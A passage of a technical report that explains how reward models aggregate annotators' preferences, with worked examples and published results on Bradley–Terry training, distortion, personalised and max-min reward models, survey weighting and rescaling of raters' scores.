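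Showing annotators some items twice to check their consistency works for people who annotate a lot. If 5% of items are repeated, an annotator needs 300 to 400 items before she has seen 15 to 20 of them twice. Participants in OpenAI's survey judged five to 20 prompts each, so most would have had to judge nearly every prompt twice. When people judge few items, a developer can estimate how noisy the whole group is but can't reliably tell who is careless.

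Repeats also miss some careless behaviour. A bot that always picks the answer on the left looks consistent unless the two answers are swapped the second time. People can also give inconsistent answers because they changed their minds for good reasons or have only a mild preference. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore suggest giving inconsistent answers less weight instead of deleting them, but leave open whether either step improves a reward model.

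Keeping individual labels makes it possible to correct a filter later, and it can also help a model predict each person's ratings. Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to predict people's harm ratings. When it was given examples of a person's own ratings, its average error was 19 points out of 100. When the examples were the crowd's average ratings, the error was 25, hardly better than the 26 with no examples, because averaging had removed nearly all the differences between people.

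A developer can also drop the assumption that each item has a single right answer. NUTMEG estimates one label per group for each item, and it estimates how careful each annotator is from how well their labels match their own group's. In the simulation, these estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with annotators' true carefulness, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes one right answer.

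NUTMEG needs more data, especially when the minority is small. Five labels per item recovered the views of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but even 15 were not enough for a 10% minority. Recruiting more people from small groups is more efficient than collecting more labels from everyone. NUTMEG also requires data on which group each annotator belongs to, and it treats disagreement within a group as error. If permissive annotators are spread evenly across demographic groups, as in the example of the 50 women and 50 men, each group's majority could outvote them. Grouping people by how they answer might help, though Ivey and colleagues did not test that.

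The easiest safeguard is to publish results with and without the filter. PluriHarms, for example, could report the average ratings and harm verdicts for all 108 people next to those for the 100 who remained. Readers could then see whether the attention checks changed the outcome or only reduced noise. A company that keeps its annotators' answers confidential could still report how many people each filter removed and how many verdicts changed as a result.

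## Training a reward model on a few comparisons per person

The developer trains a reward model on the comparisons left after filtering, and the model usually gives each answer a single score for everyone. When annotators want different things, that score combines their preferences, so the majority's preferences can outweigh a minority's even though the developer counts every comparison. With only one comparison per person, the developer may not be able to tell that the minority exists.

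### One score for everyone

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each answer has a number called its reward. If d is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then

P(annotator chooses A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the better answer 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise

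loss = −Σ log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

where the sum covers all comparisons. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to choices that people actually made. Neither formula has a term for who made the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information "hidden context", because it affects the comparisons but never reaches the reward model.

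Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B. The loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A is 0.7, which requires A's reward to exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At this stage the reward model still reflects the minority's preference, since it correctly predicts that 30% will choose B.

The loss comes in the next stage, when the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard solution, in which the trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to

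original probability × e^(reward/c)

where c is the weight of the penalty. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives A this often:

| Penalty weight c | 55% of annotators prefer A | 70% of annotators prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 88% | more than 99.9% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model reproduces the split among annotators. With a weight of 0.1 and a 70–30 split, it almost never gives the answer that 30% of them wanted. Those annotators are outweighed, since deleting them would make practically no difference to the model's answers. The developer may have chosen the weight for other reasons, such as keeping the text fluent, without thinking of it as a decision about minorities.

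### How pooled comparisons add up

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two answers, a reward model trained on unlimited data, with all pairs compared equally often, ranks the answers by their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below them.

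The Borda count depends on how often an answer wins and doesn't account for how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers feel this way, and mentioning the grant is worth −1 to each of them and +10 to each of the others. Mentioning it has an average value of +1.2, but answers that do so lose 80% of their comparisons with answers that don't, so the reward model learns to give them lower scores.

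Ignoring how strongly people feel isn't always a fault because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also proved that pooled training ranks answers by their average value when people's differences from the average behave like the same kind of random noise for every answer. When some answers divide people more than others do, the pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by average value.

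Pooled training can then favour an answer that no one strongly prefers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, at 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the other two. But they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so they get the highest reward.

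The ranking also depends on which answers annotators happen to see. In another example, two groups of equal size value three answers as follows.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers that annotators see, the reward model ranks answer 2 above answer 1. At 4%, the order reverses, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Answer 1 narrowly loses to answer 2 but does better against answer 3 than answer 2 does, so its score rises relative to answer 2's when answer 3 appears more often.

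To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated people's preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). The options were survey answers rather than chatbot responses, but people probably disagree about how an AI system should behave at least as sharply as they did on most of the survey questions.

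### What one answer per person cannot reveal

A 70–30 split can arise because 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, or because everyone is undecided and picks A 70% of the time. The data look the same with one comparison per anonymous person, but asking each person twice tells the two populations apart.

| | Chooses A twice | Chooses B twice | Chooses each once |
|---|---|---|---|
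| Two camps with fixed views | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Everyone undecided | 49% | 9% | 42% |

Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can learn how answers rank by average reward from anonymous comparisons, which carry no information about the annotators, if there are at least two answers and two types of user and the probability of a choice varies continuously with the rewards. They also proved that no M-estimator, a broad class that includes most practical training methods, can consistently estimate from such data how much the reward gap varies between people. Collecting more anonymous comparisons solves neither problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a similar result for people who always choose the answer they prefer. They showed that any method that always gives the same output from the same data will rank some population's average preferences wrongly, even with unlimited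 comparisons.

Linking two comparisons from the same person is enough for a first correction. The calculation takes the share of people who would choose A both times and subtracts the square of the overall share who choose A. In the table, that gives 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 for the two camps and 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 for the undecided population. Dividing this difference by the squared slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the average gap estimates how much the reward gap varies between people, and training can then account for that variation. The two comparisons can concern different prompts, because the software estimates from many such pairs how one choice predicts another. The method assumes that people answer afresh each time, since an undecided person who only repeats a remembered answer looks like a firm supporter.

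Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much the missing information can cost. They measure distortion, which is the highest average utility that any model could have achieved divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and β measures how strongly it affects people's choices. Their central theorem has two parts:

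- If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) when there are many possible answers.
- If each person makes two or more, the same limit applies to any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to an answer that loses to every other, where m is the number of answers.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference, which here can be the 50 believers among 1,000 people. The believers value an answer offering religious comfort at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 950 people value religious comfort at 0 and every other answer at about 0.021. If β is 5 and everyone compares religious comfort with some other answer, almost all 50 believers choose religious comfort, and so do about 450 of the others, because they are close to indifferent. The choices therefore split about 500 to 500.

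Every other pair of answers also splits evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes religious comfort from the rest. But its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other answer (0.05 versus 0.02). The method can only pick arbitrarily, and with many answers it will nearly always pick a worse one.

A developer could detect the believers with two comparisons per person. If people compare religious comfort with two other answers, 26.3% choose it both times, while any other answer wins both of its comparisons 25% of the time. The difference is small, so about 4,600 people would have to make both comparisons to clearly distinguish it from chance. The developer would also have to use the link between each person's answers. RLHF doesn't use this link, so the second part of the theorem applies to it however many comparisons each person makes.

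| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person | Upper limit on distortion for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 5.00 | 25 |

With the usual penalty for departing from the original model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that it always meets the limit in the third column. These results are worst cases for average utility, so a method with low distortion can still serve a minority badly.

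Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to detect disagreement without tracking annotators. It gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labeling which was which. In one version of the model, the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in reward when they trained it on each half separately, but only 53% when they trained it on both. The method therefore detected a large conflict that the researchers already knew about. But it has to assume a shape for the range, and it is an M-estimator, so the second result from Shirali and colleagues means it cannot measure disagreement reliably in general.

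Very detailed data bring a different difficulty, because recovering the total preference gap from them relies on people sometimes choosing against their own preference. Suppose a developer gets a judgment from every type of user on every comparison. One type favours A by 2 and another favours B by 1, so A leads by 1 in total. The two types agree on A about 24% of the time and on B about 9% of the time. The ratio of these two figures is e¹, so the unanimous judgments reveal the total gap exactly.

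Shirali and colleagues turned this into a training method that uses only the unanimous comparisons and discards the disputed ones. They also proved that some losses must discard the disputed comparisons to find the best model for the average user. This holds for any loss that depends on the prompt and answers only through the trained and original models' probabilities, if there are more than three types of user and choices follow Bradley–Terry. In a test with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium text, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. To make use of the disputed comparisons, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

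### Reward models for individuals

Few developers know in advance what types of user exist, and nobody can train a full reward model on four comparisons from one person. Two methods avoid both problems by assuming that each person's tastes are a mixture of a few common ones, much as matrix factorisation does for votes.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train a small set of shared rewards, R₁ to R_B, and give each person a weight for each:

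reward for person i = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. When a newcomer arrives, the software leaves the shared rewards unchanged and fits only her weights to her comparisons. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each person an ideal point in a space of possible answers and assumes that she prefers the answer closer to it. Her ideal point is a weighted mix of a few prototypes. A newcomer with no comparisons can start with the average of everyone seen so far, which treats her as a typical user until her comparisons show otherwise.

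With very few comparisons, LoRe's formula can go to the other extreme and put all of a person's weight on one shared reward. Suppose there are three shared rewards, which happen to correspond to brevity, warmth and caution. The answer Gita chose scores 0.2 higher on brevity, 1.0 higher on warmth and 0.5 lower on caution than the one she rejected. The best fit to this single comparison puts all of her weight on warmth. LoRe's formula has no penalty like the one that pulled her toward the average in matrix factorisation. Software that stops fitting early would give less extreme weights.

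Newcomers also depend on the shared rewards learned from earlier people. If none of those rewards reflects a wish for religious comfort, no choice of weights can express it, however many comparisons a believer makes.

Bose and colleagues tested both methods on comparisons made by real annotators. In PRISM, the methods had about four comparisons per person to learn from. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, they had 150 for each person in the main training and 50 for each newcomer. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a person's other choices.

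| Method | PRISM, people in training | PRISM, newcomers | Reddit, people in training | Reddit, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry model for all | 64.0% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

LoRe's ten-point gain for PRISM newcomers is large for so little data. PAL did slightly worse than the pooled model for newcomers on both datasets, so personalising does not automatically help people with few ratings. However, these results come from the makers of a rival method. The gains on Reddit may be smaller because its annotators differed less. Chen and colleagues complain that rigid instructions to annotators remove much of the variety from existing datasets.

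These figures are averages over people, so they reveal little about who is served worst. If LoRe predicted 75% of choices correctly for nine tenths of newcomers and 35% for the rest, its average would still be 71%. Breaking the PRISM result down by person would not reliably identify the worst served either, because each person has only about four test comparisons and a single one changes their score by 25 points. The figures also exclude the least active people. Bose and colleagues removed PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations, which left 1,286 of 1,500, and Reddit annotators with fewer than 50 comparisons, which left 40.

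### Training for the worst-served group

A developer can also optimise explicitly for the worst-served group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. It trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains one language model to maximise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest, with the usual penalty for departing from the original model. This requires either group labels or enough comparisons per person to infer the groups.

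The method is sensitive to small groups. Suppose the rewards are as follows and the penalty is negligible.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 950 other users | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 50 believers | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The believers are worse off than the others whichever answer the model gives, so max-min training always gives B. Each of the 950 loses 0.4 so that each of the 50 can gain 0.4. Somebody who puts the worst-off first might accept that, but the result also depends on the absolute level of each group's rewards, which comparisons cannot determine. Bradley–Terry uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding 1 to both of the believers' rewards fits their choices equally well. Their rewards would then be 1.0 and 1.4, the 950 would become the worst-off group, and the model would always give A.

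Shirali and colleagues proved a general version of this point. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the data. Max-min is not such a sum. A developer can still use it after fixing a common zero point, for instance by setting each group's reward for the original model's answers to zero, but the choice of zero point is a judgment about fairness that the data do not determine.

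Measurement error adds to the problem. If 50 believers each compare A and B once, the standard error of the share choosing A is up to seven percentage points, compared with under two for the 950. If several groups are equally satisfied, the one with the least reliable estimate is the most likely to appear worst off, and training then optimizes for the errors in that estimate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that max-min training served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank, which is when it most needs protection. The paper proposes a representation that all groups share, so that a small group does not depend entirely on its own data.

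*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents GLHF, a method that compares what each group gets with the best that any fixed mix of answers could have given that group. This avoids ranking groups against one another. GLHF keeps a mix of answers for every group and serves each person a weighted blend of the mixes for her groups. Each comparison updates the mixes for all of her groups, so one comparison per person is enough. The group labels substitute for the repeated comparisons used in other methods, because they link people who may have similar tastes.

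The test used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people to simulate one comparison from each person in training. One of the six overlapping groups included all participants, and the other five were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. A distortion of 1 means a group did as well as it could have with the best fixed mix.

| Training method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
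|---|---|
| GLHF with group labels | 1.08 |
| All four coffees equally often, no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF without group labels | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for everyone together | 1.28 |

Both methods that ignored groups made people better off on average, but they left the worst-served group worse off than if everyone had received a coffee at random. This comparison clearly measures people being outweighed, although the stakes are low. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a separate sample of the data, so the gap may be larger than for groups chosen without looking at any data.

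With four answers and six groups, the formula behind the formal guarantee requires about 3.9 million participants to ensure with 95% certainty that no fixed mix of answers beats the trained model by more than ten percentage points within a group that makes up 5% of participants. The experiment worked with about 3,000, so the formula is probably very cautious. The method protects only the groups that the developer names, and it helps most when members of a group agree. Annotators' backgrounds explained hardly any of the variation in PluriHarms ratings, so grouping people by background might help little there.

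### Several reward models at once

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a small set of weighted reward models without needing group labels or several comparisons per person. It trains them so that the total weight of the models that score an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B, a model with a weight of 0.7 could score A higher and another with a weight of 0.3 could score B higher. The error is the squared difference between the total weight and the share of annotators, averaged over comparisons. On this pair, the two models together have an error of zero, while a single reward model that always scores the majority's choice higher has an error of 0.3², or 0.09.

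The software builds the set one reward model at a time, training each on what the earlier ones get wrong. The developer then trains a language model for each reward model, and can let users choose one, show several answers together, or pick a model at random in proportion to the weights.

Halpern and three co-authors proved that a set of reward models needs only about 1/ε members, up to a constant factor, to keep its average error at or below ε, although finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general. They tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, which averaged 3.5, 4, 7.6 and 10 judgments per comparison. The dataset averaging 10 used scores from other models in place of people's judgments. In many cases, two to four reward models achieved a lower error than any single one could, and the gains levelled off at around six.

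That is an average over comparisons, with no separate result for the worst-served group, and squared error rises little when a small group is left out. Leaving out a 30% minority adds 0.09 to the error on each comparison where it disagrees with everyone else, but leaving out a 5% minority adds 0.0025. With four annotators per comparison, chance variation in who gets asked adds about 0.012 for a 5% minority, nearly five times as much. The software could therefore leave out the 50 believers without visibly changing its score.

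Vote shares also do not show which views go together. If 30% of annotators want religious comfort and 30% want short answers, they could be the same people or entirely different ones. A set of reward models can match both shares and still combine the two preferences in a way that suits nobody. The developer may also remove reward models that disagree with annotators unusually often. The paper proves that this reduces accuracy only slightly and presents it as a safeguard against extreme views. Because the test averages over all subjects, reward models for people who differ from the majority on one subject should pass, but those for people who differ on nearly everything may not.

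### Noise and rules for everyone

A person's few comparisons may not reflect a stable preference. If someone clicks at random on four comparisons and the software has ten unrelated shared rewards to explain the clicks, there is a 48% chance that at least one reward agrees with all four. The software will therefore often find a taste where there is none. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising to them. The contradictions they found in PRISM make this a serious concern for the data on which LoRe did best. Noise cannot explain LoRe's accuracy on unseen choices, but it could explain why that accuracy stops at 71%.

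Annotators may also disagree because they understand the question differently. One person may take a "helpful" answer to be one that is informative, another one that is emotionally supportive, and a third one that contains practical steps. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the question in that case. Repeating items does not expose the problem, since each person can apply her own reading consistently.

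Even when preferences are real and well measured, some behaviour has to be the same for all users. Shirali and colleagues give accuracy and safety as cases where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual taste. An assistant should not change the date of an election for people who would prefer a different one, or help a user with a weapon because her weights favour permissive answers. A single model is also necessary when the user's type is unknown. In these cases personalisation cannot help the minority, and the developer must still choose how to combine everyone's preferences.

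Coyne notes that people often consider majority rule binding even on those who lose, particularly when there are many votes and everyone has a chance to win some of them. That defence works for annotators who lose on humour but win on privacy, but it is much weaker for a group that loses on everything it cares about. A developer who collects one anonymous comparison per person cannot find out whether such a group exists.

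## Reweighting and rescaling people who answered little

When a developer knows who gave each answer, it can correct for how much each person answered. Weights can stop a few prolific annotators from dominating a result, or make the answers of an under-recruited group count for more. Rescaling makes the scores of harsh and generous raters comparable. Neither method adds information about people who didn't answer, and both can give a few answers a lot of influence.

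### Counting answers or counting people

Suppose 50 annotators compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include a safety warning. Ines compares 500 pairs and always picks the answer with the warning. The other 49 compare ten pairs each and always pick the one without. Of the 990 choices, 500 (51%) favour warnings, although 98% of the annotators don't want them. The usual loss for a reward model sums over all comparisons, so the model would learn to score answers with warnings slightly higher.

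The developer can instead give each person equal weight by dividing the weight of each answer by the number of answers that person gave. Each of Ines's choices then has a weight of 1/500 and each of the other people's choices 1/10, so support for warnings falls to 2%. Approval rates for a single Polis statement do not need this correction, because nobody votes on the same statement twice. The problem arises when software pools answers to many items, such as to train a reward model.

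Counting people has its own weakness, since someone who clicked once without thinking counts as much as someone who gave 500 careful answers. If volume has nothing to do with opinion, the most precise estimate gives a person with n answers a total weight of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If r is 0, every answer is fresh evidence and the formula counts answers. If r is 1, a person's later answers only repeat the first, and it counts people. With r at 0.1, Ines gets a weight of 9.8 and the others 5.3 each, so she has about 4% of the total. But volume often does go with opinion, because people who care about a subject answer more questions on it. Counting people is then the safer choice.

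### Weighting by the chance of answering

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for people who were less likely to answer. The software estimates each person's propensity, p, which is the chance that someone with their recorded traits gives an answer, and divides the answer by it:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (answer / p)

The sum covers the people who answered, and N is the number who could have answered. In the first section's example, 80 of the 100 people in one group saw a statement and 64 supported it. In the other group, 40 of 100 saw it and 8 supported it, so raw approval was 60%. The formula gives 64/0.8 + 8/0.4 = 100 supporters out of 200, which is the true rate of 50%.

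The weights become unreliable when propensities are small. If only one in 50 people of some type answers, each respondent represents 50 people, so one mistaken click counts 50 times.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested such weights on ratings of AI answers. They simulated raters dropping out, as well as rater pools and conversations that differed from the ones they wanted to learn about. One test used conversations from PRISM, with GPT-5 ratings in place of human ones. Another used conversations and human ratings from DICES.

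| Method | PRISM test: average error (scale 1–100) | 95% interval contains the truth | DICES test: average error (scale 1–4) | 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting made the estimates worse in both tests, though it helped in a third test on fully artificial data. The software had to estimate weights from the text of the conversations as well as from raters' traits, which is much harder than weighting by a few age groups. The formula also divides by the number of people rather than by the sum of the weights, so weights that are too small overall pull the estimate toward zero. That may explain part of the 25-point error.

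The doubly robust method in the last row predicts everybody's rating, averages the predictions, and then corrects that average using the weighted real answers. Suppose a model predicts 70% support in the first group of the example above and 40% in the second, when the truth is 80% and 20%. The average prediction is 55%. Among the people who answered, the model predicted 56 supporters in the first group, where there were 64, and 16 in the second, where there were 8. The correction is (8/0.8 − 8/0.4)/200, or −5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the true figure of 50%. If the predictions are right and the weights wrong, the prediction errors average zero and the estimate is still right.

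This method's predictions draw partly on a language model's imitations of people with given traits. The imitations can be poor, and GPT-5's correlated at only 0.43 with the real ratings in DICES. But the method uses them only to estimate an average, so it does not enter a guess in anyone's row of the matrix.

### Weighting by group

Pollsters more often weight by demographic group, a method called post-stratification. A person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this to training data by copying labels. In the paper's simulation, half the population sees tweets as offensive more readily than the other half, but this sensitive half supplies only three of the nine labels on each tweet. Its weight is 0.5/0.33, or 1.5, and the other half's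 is 0.75. The first weight is twice the second, so the software copies each of the sensitive half's labels once.

Models trained on the unbalanced labels misjudged how many people would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two halves moved further apart. Copying the labels removed nearly all of this extra error. Accuracy at classifying tweets as offensive or not also fell as the halves moved apart, but it was similar whichever labels the models were trained on. A developer who compared only accuracy would therefore have missed the problem. For hate speech, a rarer label, copying did not help overall, although it seemed to help on ambiguous tweets.

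The simulation suits the method unusually well because Eckman and colleagues knew which half each label came from and deleted the sensitive half's labels at random, so the remaining labels represented that half fairly.

Post-stratification is unstable when a group has few members in the sample. If a group has only five people in the sample and all five approve of a statement, the estimate for the whole group is 100% approval. Multilevel regression with post-stratification first pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, more strongly when the group has fewer answers, and then combines the groups by their shares of the population. A simple version gives the group's own average a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the group's number of answers and k is a constant, and gives the overall average the remaining weight. With k at 20 and overall approval at 50%, the estimate for the group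 of five falls from 100% to 60%, while a group with 500 unanimous approvals would get 98%. This usually improves accuracy, but like the predictions for Gita, it assigns part of the majority's view to a group that answered little.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, use this approach to rank 28 chatbots. Their employer, the recruitment platform Prolific, supplied 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, who each talked to two anonymous models at once and chose a winner. The software estimates each model's overall skill, plus adjustments for participants' age, ethnicity and politics, and averages the adjustments using census data.

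Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. A ranking based mostly on young users would therefore mislead older users.

Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers from each of 22 groups, so even small groups have at least 1,848 comparisons and the software does not have to extrapolate from only a few answers. But the model just adds together the adjustments for each group, so it cannot represent a preference specific to a combination of groups, such as one that only older Hispanic Republicans share. Gender, education and income are also missing.

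Group weights can correct more when opinions are closely tied to group membership. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings, but *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that raters' demographics and cultural region each help predict safety ratings, even after accounting for differences between individual raters and items.

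Even perfect weights only restore a group to its share of the population. If believers make up 5% of the population and 2% of the sample, weighting raises their share of the result to 5%, and the other 95% can still outweigh them.

### What weights cost

Unequal weights make an estimate less certain. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a standard measure of this loss, the effective sample size:

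(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

With 900 people at weight 1 and 100 at weight 5, the weights add up to 1,400 and their squares to 3,400. The effective sample size is 1,400²/3,400, or about 576, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 576 equally weighted ones. For a statement with 50% approval, the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 4.1 percentage points.

Analysts often cap large weights to limit this. Capping them at 3 in the example raises the effective sample size to 800, but it also cuts the 100 people's share of the total weight from 36% to 25%. If 36% was their true share of the population, the cap brings back some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove.

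Copying labels makes the dataset larger without adding information, and it also reduces the effective sample size. Each tweet in the offensive-language simulation ends up with 12 labels, made up of six that count once and three that count twice, which gives an effective sample size of 8.

The formula also shows the problem with counting answers in the first example. Ines has a total weight of 500 and the other 49 annotators have 10 each, so the effective number of people is 990²/254,900, or 3.8, compared with 50 if the developer gives each person equal weight.

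### When the reason for silence is missing

Using any of these weights means assuming that people who answered resemble people with the same recorded traits who did not. Weighting can't fix data that are missing not at random, and it can make the bias worse.

| | People | True supporters | Supporters who answer | Opponents who answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 900 | 450 | 270 | 270 |
| Older | 100 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

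True approval is 47%. Most older opponents don't answer, for a reason nobody recorded. The unweighted approval rate is 285 out of 560, or 50.9%. Weighting by age gives the older group its proper 10% share, but 75% of the older people who answered are supporters, so the estimate rises to 52.5%. The error grows from 3.9 to 5.5 points because weighting gives more influence to older respondents, who don't represent older people as a whole.

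A doubly robust estimate would fail too, since its predictions are based on the same answers. Guerdan and colleagues state this assumption and give examples of how it could be false. Raters with weak English may fail quality checks and also rate answers differently, and some raters opt out of judging disturbing material. If the developer recorded how well raters know English, it could include that in the weights.

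Such losses are common. In DICES, 19 of 123 raters (15%) were excluded for failing attention checks. In PRISM, 104 of 1,500 people (7%) completed the background survey but gave no ratings.

A developer can collect more answers from the groups it understands least instead of reweighting or rescaling the answers it has. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a language model to predict how different groups would rate an item, then spends a limited budget for human answers on the groups where the predictions are worst. In two rating tasks, this reduced the error for the groups that were hardest to predict. The method still requires some members of those groups to answer.

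### Harsh and generous raters

Weighting changes how much a score counts but not the score itself. This is a problem for datasets with numerical ratings, such as PRISM and PluriHarms, because one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. If everyone rates every item, these differences mostly cancel out in comparisons between items. In sparse data, however, an item's average can depend on whether harsh or generous raters happened to score it.

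*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with four items and two types of voter who agree completely about the items' merits. One type scores items 1 to 3 and gives each one point less than its true value. The other scores items 2 to 4, doubling each true value and adding two.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
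| Harsh voter | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Generous voter | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | −3 | −1 | 2 | 6 |

The averages put the items in the right order but distort the distances. Item 4 appears far better than item 3, when it is only slightly better. If the two voters swap items, the order is wrong too. The harsh voter then gives items 2 to 4 scores of −2, 0 and 1, and the generous voter gives items 1 to 3 scores of −2, 0 and 4, so item 3 averages 2 and item 4 averages only 1.

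Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 fails when people rate different items. Suppose 100 items are numbered by their true values, and everyone rates items 1 and 2 plus one other. Each person scores that other item highest, so it becomes 1, and items 3 to 100 all end up tied. Allouah and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every method that normalises each person's scores separately and then combines them item by item can fail in this way, so the software has to compare people with one another.

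### Finding a common scale

Their algorithm, Mehestan, does this in four steps:

1. It stretches each person's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of people who rated at least two of the same items, it compares the gaps between their scores, and adjusts each person's scale toward everyone else's.
3. It compares the scores that people gave to the same items, and shifts each person's scores up or down to match.
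4. It combines the adjusted scores for each item, using a form of median that limits any one person's influence.

In the example, the first step turns the harsh voter's scores into 0, 0.33 and 1, and the generous voter's into 0, 0.67 and 1. Both voters rated items 2 and 3 and now score them 0.67 apart, so the second step changes nothing. But the harsh voter's scores for these items are 0.33 higher, so the third step lowers all the harsh voter's scores by 0.17 and raises all the generous voter's by 0.17. The four items end up at −0.17, 0.17, 0.83 and 1.17, with distances in the correct ratio of 1 to 2 to 1.

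Mehestan has two guarantees. *Lipschitz resilience* means that deleting one person's scores changes no item's result by more than a chosen limit, L. *Sparse unanimity* means that if everyone has the same underlying preferences, the algorithm recovers them despite the gaps and the different scales. This requires every two people to have rated at least two items in common, with different scores for each, and every item to have at least

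(8/L) × (largest difference between true values / smallest difference)²

ratings. In the example, with L at 0.1, that is 80 × (4/1)², or 1,280 ratings per item. Without any limit on influence, one voter of each type would be enough. The formula gives a number that is always sufficient, so fewer may do in practice.

The requirement about shared items is hard to meet in large consultations. In the consultation on the future of Europe, two participants would have had an average of only 0.06 items in common if the votes had been ratings of randomly chosen items.

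Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 items, keeping some voters from rating the best items and others from rating the worst. When voters rated enough items, Mehestan recovered the true values well, while a simpler method that stretches each person's scores separately and takes medians did not. When voters rated very few items, Mehestan did worse than the simpler method because too few people had rated the same items. A limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when all voters were honest, and improved it considerably when some submitted random scores for every item.

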